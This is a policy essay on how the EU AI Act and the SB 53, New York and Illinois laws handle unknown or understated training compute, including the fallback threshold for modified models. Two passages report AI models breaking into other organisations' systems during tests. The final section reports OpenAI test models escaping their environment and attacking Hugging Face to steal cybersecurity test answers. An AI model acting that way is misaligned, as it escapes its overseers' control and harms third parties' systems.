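The phrase "reasonably likely" points to a stricter reading. If every total within the margin is equally probable, a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP has about an 8 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, and a model estimated at 9.5 × 10^24 has about a 41 per cent chance. The Commission has not explained whether 41 per cent counts as "reasonably likely". If it required a notice whenever the upper end of the margin passed 10^25, the notification threshold would in effect fall to 7.7 × 10^24.

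The invented model from earlier had an architecture estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 operations and a hardware estimate of 1.11 × 10^25, a difference within the margin. If two providers had this same model and both followed the guidelines, the one that used only the architecture formula would not notify, while the one that used only the hardware formula would.

The Commission allows the margin partly because providers must estimate compute before training ends. But it does not narrow the margin afterwards, when the provider has full records of the run. A provider with an early estimate of 9 × 10^24 has little reason to replace it with a more accurate one that might exceed 10^25.

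It is also unclear what would happen to a provider whose honest estimate turned out to be too low. The stricter duties would have applied from when the model passed the threshold. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach. A provider that had documented its method and stayed within the margin would have a good argument that it was not negligent. The guidelines could not guarantee that this argument would succeed, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

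### Arguing that the model is not that capable

A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notice. These arguments concern the model's capabilities, and the provider bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines set out no procedure for a provider that gives notice and then finds that its compute was below 10^25 operations.

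A provider that contests its classification should submit the model's benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises it to include anything else relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters and training examples. For a language model, these are close to the inputs of the architecture formula, so the provider may be giving the Commission what it needs to recalculate the compute. A provider that only notifies the Commission can leave these details out.

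The Commission will accept a provider's arguments only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, along with benchmark scores and other evidence. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the level of capability that keeps a model in the tier rises as models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have had a better chance of leaving the tier in late 2026 than in August 2025, when the rules took effect.

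A provider cannot use safeguards, existing or planned, as grounds for leaving the tier. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce risks.

A provider must meet the duties while it contests the classification. The Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response before rejecting its arguments, and after a rejection the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, so a provider that notifies in March and succeeds in September is under the stricter duties for six months. That provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or if it learns that the Commission relied on incorrect or incomplete information.

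For a developer whose model would be only just above the threshold, rebuttal is therefore an expensive alternative to stopping just short of it.

### When no notice arrives

Erben and colleagues treat verifying declared compute and searching for undeclared training runs as separate problems. A regulator can check a declared figure, but it first has to discover an undeclared run, perhaps by monitoring large computing clusters.

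An understated compute total and a hidden training run can look the same to the Commission, because the provider sends no notice in either case. If a provider falsely puts its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, the Commission sees that figure only if it asks for it.

Insiders are one possible source of information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower tool for engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, runs the tool. Companies that build products on a model have their own complaints channel, but it covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the duty to notify is in Article 52. Such a company would presumably have to complain instead that the provider was neglecting the systemic-risk duties in Article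 55. A rival developer that does not build on the model cannot use that channel or the general complaints tool, which excludes the duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission can also act on a formal alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

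Once the Commission suspects a particular provider, it can demand documentation and further information under Article 91. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong answer, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for such an evaluation. The Commission may ask for access to the model's source code, its weights (the values of its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and it may require as much access as the provider's own employees have. These powers suit tests of what a model can do. The regulation has no provisions on verifying training compute, and the machines that trained the model are not on its list of what the Commission may access. The Commission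 could count the parameters, P, from the weights, but it would also need the number of training tokens, D, to apply the architecture formula. It would have to rely on the provider for that number unless the source code or other records revealed it.

The Commission may then place the model in the stricter tier by designation. Article 52(1) says that it "may decide" to do so, which leaves it free not to. The legal ground makes a large difference to the provider:

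- If the provider failed to notify a model that met the condition, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model met it, and the Commission can also fine the provider for the missing notice.
- If the Commission relies on other evidence of the model's capabilities or impact, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision.

Apart from the rule for modified models, only the compute threshold currently triggers the duty to notify. The Commission therefore has to establish that a model's compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP before it can designate the model for a missing notice. Suppose a model passed the threshold in January and the Commission designates it in October. If the Commission can prove the compute, it can hold the provider responsible for nine months of neglected duties. If it can't, it can still show that the model is highly capable, but the duties then begin only in October,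 and a provider that successfully concealed its compute escapes responsibility for the earlier months.

### Fines for a missing or false figure

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum is 60 million, the fine used in several of the earlier examples. For one with a turnover of 6 billion, it is 180 million.

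The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, according to Mondaq. Companies that mislead the authorities about AI systems, the products built on models, face a fine of at most 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent. A model provider can therefore be fined as much for a false answer as for neglecting the duties that a true answer would have triggered. A provider that has not yet received a request has given no false answer, and the Commission has to prove that it should have notified.

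A developer can still be fined after withdrawing the model. The Commission's procedural regulation gives it five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if the conduct was continuous. Each information request restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. In the earlier calculation, a developer that was detected late never paid the cost of the duties, C. Under these time limits, the developer still saves C but is more likely to pay the fine, F.

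Losing access to the European market could cost more than either. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thought that an order to stop using a system until its compliance was proven could harm a company more than a single fine.

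### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duty to notify and the Commission's power to designate models both began on 2 August 2025. Providers already training a model above the threshold had two weeks to comply. But the Commission could not demand information or impose fines until 2 August 2026, so for the first year it depended on what providers chose to send and what it could learn elsewhere.

A late revision of the Act left this arrangement in place. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. As Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's procedural rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings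 Implementing Act*.

The first information requests went out later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Mätzler is probably the better source for when they were sent, because his firm represents model providers. On 1 September, the Commission publicly confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

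One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring. Another, about copyright, went to companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The published accounts mention no question about training compute. The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer, and these incidents drew far more official attention than any doubt about compute figures.

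Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said at a briefing on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. A month later, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' answers, including some from Chinese developers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that a request for information does not establish a breach.

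It is unclear how many providers have notified the Commission. Mätzler reports that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office must have had some idea of which providers belonged in the stricter tier. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have made public such a list, a count of notifications, or any designation or fine under these rules.

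The threshold has not changed, though several governments and experts want it to. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can raise it under Article 51(3) without passing a new law. As of April 2026, it had not committed to doing so, and tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

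The Commission has also promised to review its guidelines in light of experience, but the web page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offers the July 2025 text, with the same 30 per cent margin. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and kept the margin, estimates from 7.7 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would still leave it unclear whether a model belongs in the tier, though this would probably affect fewer models.

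## The European Union's substitute threshold for modified models

The European Commission has one explicit fallback rule for unknown training compute. It applies to companies that modify someone else's model, usually by fine-tuning it on more data, and it substitutes another value for the missing figure.

### The one-third rule and its fallback

According to the AI Act's preamble, a modified model can count as a new model, but the Act does not specify when the company that modified it becomes its provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers the company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

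The modifier may not have that figure. If the Commission cannot expect it to know the original's training compute, for example because the original provider has not disclosed it, and the modifier cannot estimate it either, a fixed line applies:

- If the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- Otherwise, the line is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

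The duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold also depend on the original model. If the original is not a systemic-risk model, the modifier has only the lighter provider duties, and only for the modification. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties.

The Commission made the main rule relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. By the architecture formula, training a whole dense model with P parameters on M further tokens takes 6 × P × M operations. This is M / D of the original compute, where D is the number of tokens used in the original training. The number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier only has to compare token counts. The fixed thresholds do not adjust for model size. A company can train a model with 1 billion parameters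 on 5.6 trillion further tokens before it reaches 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but for a model with 100 billion parameters the limit is 56 billion tokens.

### How far the substitute is from the true line

Each substitute is the threshold the one-third rule would give if the original model had used exactly 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP in training. Most original models used more than the compute threshold for their tier, so the substitute is usually stricter than the one-third rule applied to their actual compute.

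| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | True line | Substitute | Effect of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose despite low compute | 5 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2 times more lenient |
| No systemic risk | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 40 times stricter |
| No systemic risk | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 99 times stricter |
| Systemic risk, above the threshold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 times stricter |
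| Systemic risk, by designation | 3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 times more lenient |

For the original at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a thousand chips like those in the earlier example, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take about 39 days to reach the true threshold and 23 hours to reach the substitute.

The substitute is lenient when the original model used less compute than the threshold on which the substitute is based. This can happen in the systemic-risk tier because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose it designates a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company modifies that model with 2 × 10^24, two-thirds of the original compute. The Commission considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a change affects systemic risk. But if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the substitute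 applies, and the modification is too small to make the company a provider. This error is smaller than most of the others in the table, but it exempts a company from the strictest duties.

If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the substitute would rise to 3.3 × 10^25 and would be too lenient for every designated model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

### What counts as being unable to estimate

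A modifier rarely needs to know exactly how much compute was used to train the original model. To stay under the threshold, it only has to show that the original used at least three times as much compute as the modification. For example, if the original used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification used 2 × 10^23, the modifier has to show that the original used at least 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so even an estimate of one-sixth the true figure would be enough.

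The Commission itself makes estimates from incomplete information. For one language model in its guidelines, it took 370,000 chip-hours from the model's published documentation, assumed 50 per cent utilisation and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold for modifying that model would be a third of this, or 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 per cent utilisation, the lowest value that Erben and colleagues consider typical, the threshold would be 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is still well above the substitute threshold, so a cautious estimate can leave the modifier much better off than no estimate.

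It is less clear whether a rough estimate counts. Suppose the modifier can establish only that the original used between 2 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's standard for accuracy is 30 per cent, and no single figure is within 30 per cent of every value in that range. Arguably, then, the modifier cannot estimate the compute and the substitute applies, even though a modification of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would be at most a tenth of the original. Accepting a reliable lower bound would make more sense, but the Commission has not confirmed that it would do so. It also has not explained how much effort a modifier must make before it can call the figure impossible to estimate.

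Closer to the one-third threshold, even two acceptable estimates may not show whether a modification exceeds it, because the modifier has to estimate its own compute as well as the original model's. If the first estimate is too low and the second too high, each by the full 30 per cent margin, the true ratio is 1.3 / 0.7, or 1.86, times the estimated one. Allowing for the opposite errors too, if the estimated ratio is anywhere from 18 to 62 per cent, the true ratio could be on either side of one-third.

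A company that fine-tunes a closed model through an online service may see neither the parameters nor the chips, so it may be unable to calculate the compute used even for its own modification. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may help decide who made the modification in such cases, which could make the original provider responsible. The fallback probably matters most to companies that have downloaded the weights. They can count the parameters but may not know how many tokens the model was trained on.

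### Who pays for the missing figure

A modifier that used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to modify the original model, which was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, has no provider duties if it knows the original figure but becomes a provider if it does not. It should be willing to spend up to the cost of those duties to find out. In the designation example, the incentive is reversed, and the modifier that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP is better off not knowing. The substitute threshold applies only if the modifier cannot estimate the figure, and only this condition prevents it from choosing not to find out.

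The original provider bears none of these costs. The AI Office can often obtain the compute figure from the provider's technical documentation, but companies that build on the model receive separate documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the model's architecture, its parameters and the origin of its training data among the contents of this separate documentation, but not compute. Providers that qualify for the open-source exemption don't have to supply this documentation either. The modifier therefore depends on the provider choosing to share the figure.

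The provider may prefer not to disclose its model's training compute. Rivals could use the figure to estimate how much it spent, and the Commission would ask questions about a total near 10^25 FLOP. If the provider sells its own fine-tuned versions, it may also gain when competitors that modify its model have more duties. But a provider that wants many companies to build on its model has a reason to publish the figure, and a large customer can require it by contract.

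Small customers have less influence. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and struggled to get the required documentation from OpenAI. The company turned out not to need it for compliance, because it had only changed the prompts and connected the model to other documents.

Ayres and Gertner's penalty defaults work because the party that has the information loses by withholding it. Here the loss falls on the party that lacks it, as it would have in *Hadley v Baxendale* if the court had made the carrier pay for lost profits that the miller never mentioned. If 50 companies modify the same model and each spends 50,000 euros on duties it would not have had under the true compute figure, together they spend 2.5 million euros that the provider could have saved them by publishing that figure.

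Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that duties should fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply, and that this favors regulating original developers rather than the many companies downstream. The same principle supports requiring providers to give modifiers the compute figure. A provider that wanted to keep the exact figure secret could disclose a lower bound, or the AI Office could confirm whether a particular modification was below the one-third threshold.

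The problem is likely to be worst for older models, whose providers may not have prepared any documentation yet because their deadline is August 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* objects that modifiers, many of them small firms, could have duties before the original provider does, which it calls a disproportionate and unfair burden. In November 2025, Endal and colleagues still considered it unclear how the rules applied to such modifiers.

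### When the original's tier is unknown too

To choose between the two substitutes, the modifier has to know whether the original is a systemic-risk model. That usually depends on whether its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP, which the modifier does not know. The modifier could instead check the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, but the Commission has apparently not yet published it.

Suppose the modification used 10^24 FLOP. If the original model has no systemic risk, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the modifier becomes a provider with the lighter duties. If the original has systemic risk, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the modifier has no provider duties, even though the original is more dangerous. Above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the modifier is a provider in either case, but it doesn't know whether it has to write some documentation or carry out a full assessment of systemic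 risk.

The Commission has no separate rule for cases where the original model's tier is unknown. The lower threshold applies whenever the original is not a systemic-risk model, but it is unclear whether this depends on the model's actual tier or on what the modifier can establish about it. A careful modifier would use the lower threshold, since the duties it triggers are relatively light. This precaution does not help when the modification uses more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

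The substitute threshold can determine whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, but not whether the new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. When a new model starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute that produced those weights towards the new model's total. If a company adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model whose original compute is known only to be between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the total is between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company cannot tell whether the presumption applies. The substitute replaces only the one-third threshold and does not provide a value for the original model's compute in this total.

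### From the April draft to the July guidelines

In the European Commission's April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, the AI Office proposed the fixed values as the main rule. The threshold for modified general-purpose models was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 threshold the Office was then considering for general-purpose models. If the original model had systemic risk, the threshold for modifications was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier needed to know whether the original had systemic risk, but not how much compute was used to train it.

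The relative rule in the July guidelines requires the original model's training compute, and the Commission kept the fixed values for cases where that figure was missing. It had also raised the general-purpose threshold to 10^23 FLOP, which made the lower fixed value ten times as high. A modifier that used 2 × 10^23 FLOP on an original model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would have been a provider under the April draft, but under the July guidelines it is a provider only if it cannot know or estimate the original model's compute.

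The Commission also dropped a second test. Under the April draft, a modifier of a model without systemic risk would have entered the stricter tier if the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. This test applied only if the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. Otherwise, the modifier stayed out of the stricter tier by default. Hacker and Holweg praised the test because it would have kept companies from avoiding the stricter duties by splitting development between them.

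Without it, a modifier can add 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to an original model trained with 8 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The modification uses 31 per cent as much compute as the original, so the modifier does not become a provider unless the Commission finds a significant change on other grounds. The same gap exists for any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

Some published summaries do not clearly distinguish the main rule from the fallback. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, for example, presents the fixed values as though they defined the one-third rule. A company that relied on it could apply the threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP even when it knew the true threshold was 40 times higher.

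Endal and colleagues report that the consultation brought out limitations of a compute threshold and that the AI Office acknowledged them. One is that modifiers may find it hard to estimate compute reliably without information from the original provider. Another is that a modification that takes little compute can still change a model's risks substantially. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning made a model behave in harmful and unexpected ways. They would keep the compute threshold but also treat a modifier as a provider if a check of the modification's likely consequences revealed major risks.

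In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. They also discuss proxies such as compute and data. A modifier can usually run both models, so it could compare them without knowing how much compute trained the original.

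In July, the Commission said that few modifications currently met the one-third criterion, but that more might do so as companies used more compute to modify models. Its FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This description is more plausible when the original model's compute is known. A company that cannot know or estimate that figure can cross the lower substitute threshold by running a thousand chips for a day.

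## California, New York and Illinois: relying on the developer's own count

The duties in the three American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and each developer works out for itself whether it has such a model. None of the laws sets a fixed line, as the Commission does, for when the compute figure is missing. California's law came first, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

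### What counts towards 10^26 operations

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot lower its total by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

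The total also includes any training after the original run. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and makes three products from it, each with another 10^25. The base model is below the 10^26 threshold, but each product comes to 1.05 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. A developer that counted only the additional training would put each product at a tenth of the threshold.

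SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount of compute on it. A developer can therefore have duties before its training run reaches 10^26 operations, but the best evidence of its intent is a training plan that only the developer holds.

The wording also matters for companies that modify someone else's model. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds the threshold, but neither company's own compute does. On the most natural reading, the result is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for it. On the same reading, modifiers need to know only their own compute, which avoids the difficulty they have in the EU.

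A second test, based on revenue, decides how many duties a frontier developer has. A developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A state can check revenue against accounts and tax returns far more easily than it can check compute.

| Under SB 53 | Developer with no model above 10^26 | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
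|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | No | Basic facts only | Yes, with risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty under the act | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Why the absence of a fallback rule is a low default

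SB 53 contains no presumption about a model's compute, substitute value, estimation method or margin of error. No agency can designate a particular model for the stricter tier. An earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

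A frontier developer doesn't have to tell the state that it is one. Its transparency report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to record how they calculated that compute.

If the Attorney General sued a developer for failing to publish the required documents, the Attorney General would have to prove that training took more than 10^26 operations. Without that proof, the claim would fail and the developer would continue without the duties. This low default follows from the ordinary burden of proof, since no clause in SB 53 creates it.

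The Legislature did shift the burden of proof elsewhere in the same act. When an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A similar clause could have required a developer to prove that its model was below the threshold once the state had produced some evidence that it was above.

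Like California's definition, those in New York and Illinois contain no presumption about unknown compute. From January 2027, a developer that hides or does not know its compute will therefore be in much the same position in all three states.

### What a false figure could cost

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. A statement that a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is not obviously about any of these. The Attorney General might argue that it misled the public about risk, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

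A developer that understates its compute is more likely to break the law by not publishing the required documents. The good-faith exemption does not cover missing documents, so an honest mistake about compute could also be a violation, although the fine depends on severity. Only large frontier developers can be fined, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has duties under the act but faces no civil penalty under it for neglecting them.

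Suppose complying costs a large developer 2 million dollars, and it would still have to comply if the state caught it. By the earlier formula, a fine of 1 million dollars makes hiding the model unprofitable only if the chance of detection is at least 67 per cent. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum fine at 10 million dollars, which would have lowered the required chance to 17 per cent. The maximum applies to each violation, so a court could also impose a larger total. If it counted a missing framework and missing reports on five models as six violations, the fine could reach 6 million dollars, and a 25 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

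Developers that would have published these documents anyway have much less to gain by lying. The Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If complying with the act costs such a company only an extra 200,000 dollars, a fine of 1 million dollars deters it from lying as long as the chance of detection is at least 17 per cent. The low default is riskier with a large developer that has no framework and does not want one.

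In New York, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the act in December 2025.

### Which employees can report an undercount

SB 53's new whistleblower protections probably do not cover the engineers who ran the training, because the protections apply to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments left out contractors, among others, according to the committee's analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

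Even a safety employee could have difficulty winning a retaliation case, because the new protections restrict only frontier developers. If the employer maintains that all its models are below 10^26 operations, the employee may have to prove otherwise, which requires the same evidence that the state lacks.

Older California law is more useful here because it protects employees of any company who report to the authorities what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly leaves that protection in place, and a training engineer could rely on it without proving the exact compute total. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, but it allows a court to award legal fees to an employee who wins a case under its new protections.

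### The developer's "reasonable" assessment in SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have given legal force to the developer's own estimate, but only of cost. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. According to the same committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, developers would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A version of the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* uses the same phrase for fine-tuning that costs more than 10 million dollars.

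Under that wording, a reasonable assessment would have decided the matter even if it was wrong, so the state would have had to show that the assessment was unreasonable. The price chosen for a chip-hour could easily have determined the outcome. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. They cost 139 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour, but 97 million at 1.40 dollars, which is just below the threshold.

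The phrase did not apply to the number of operations, and SB 53 has neither the phrase nor the cost test. Coverage in California now legally depends on how many operations the training actually took, but in practice the developer's assessment decides coverage unless somebody challenges it. SB 1047 would have made a challenge easier, because it would have required independent audits, given the Attorney General access to unredacted records and obliged operators of computing clusters to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model.

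### Whether outsiders can verify coverage

The Legislature did recognise the problem. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The California Department of Technology has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
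- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that it will be subject to the law
- how complicated it is to determine who is subject to the law
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify it, "with an aim toward definitions that are verifiable" by outsiders

Training compute does well on the third point and badly on the fifth, while a test of a model's abilities would do roughly the reverse. The criteria echo the 2025 report of a working group that Newsom convened after his veto. The group noted that thresholds differ in when they can be determined, how easily they can be measured and whether outsiders can verify them, and it advised policymakers to keep the option of replacing the metric. The committee's analysis confirms that the department may recommend criteria based on capability.

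The department can only recommend changes to the definition, so even if it concluded that nobody outside a company could verify a compute total, the definition would stay as it is until the Legislature amended it. The department collected public comments through an online form until 1 June 2026 and told participants not to include confidential information, so developers could not use the form to submit private training records.

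The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's page for tracking it, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in early August 2026.

*Trust but Verify* names the choice of which companies are subject to the law as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The title refers to the approach behind SB 53, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies check the companies' claims. For training compute, SB 53 supplies the trust but gives the state no means of its own to check. (One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also led the 2025 working group and has since joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.)

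### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or explain how Anthropic had counted.

If the statement is correct under the state definitions, most of those models are not frontier models. In California, Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them, report incidents involving them, or cover them in its safety framework. Its revenue is well above 500 million dollars, so a single model above the threshold would still make it a large frontier developer, with all the duties for that model. "Most" suggests that there was at least one. A developer with no model above the threshold, and no plan to train one, would have no duties under SB 53.

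The practical difference may be small at first, because Anthropic publishes system cards, which are long documents about its models, and SB 53 accepts a system card that contains the required information. But a company can shorten or stop a voluntary publication at any time, and the state cannot fine it for doing so.

Outsiders can check very little of the statement. It does not identify which models were below the threshold, so even someone with a good estimate for one model could not show that McCandlish was wrong. The year's most capable Claude model could be on either side of the threshold. The statement covers only released models, whereas SB 53 also covers models a company uses internally. It also does not place any model above or below the European threshold of 10^25.

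The counting method could determine whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a model's main training run took 7 × 10^25 operations, and reinforcement learning used another 2 × 10^25 to update the model and 4 × 10^25 to generate the attempts it learned from. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the attempts and 1.3 × 10^26 with them, and the state definitions do not specify which total to use. Distillation raises a similar question. If Anthropic trained smaller models to imitate a much larger one and left the larger model's compute out of their totals, it could honestly report that most of its models were below 10^26.

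Anthropic had no duty to disclose any of this, but it may have had reasons to. A developer that gets strong results from less compute looks efficient to customers and investors. If Anthropic had said nothing, people might also have assumed higher totals, as in Grossman's example of the unlabelled boxes. By that logic, a sceptical reader should assume that the models' training compute was just below 10^26, since Anthropic could have stated a lower limit if one had been true.

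The statement also helps anyone who wants to replace the compute test or lower its threshold, for example to 10^25 for large developers only, because it suggests that the current definition misses many models from a leading developer. It came within weeks of the deadline for the Department of Technology's review. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, so it may want the law to keep covering models like its own, but it could equally want to establish that most of its models are exempt. The statement alone does not show which motive was stronger, because under a low default a company can make such a statement without having to prove it.

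### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules depended on a different threshold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment in late July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and about 700 AI agents joined the attack, Mission Local reported. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

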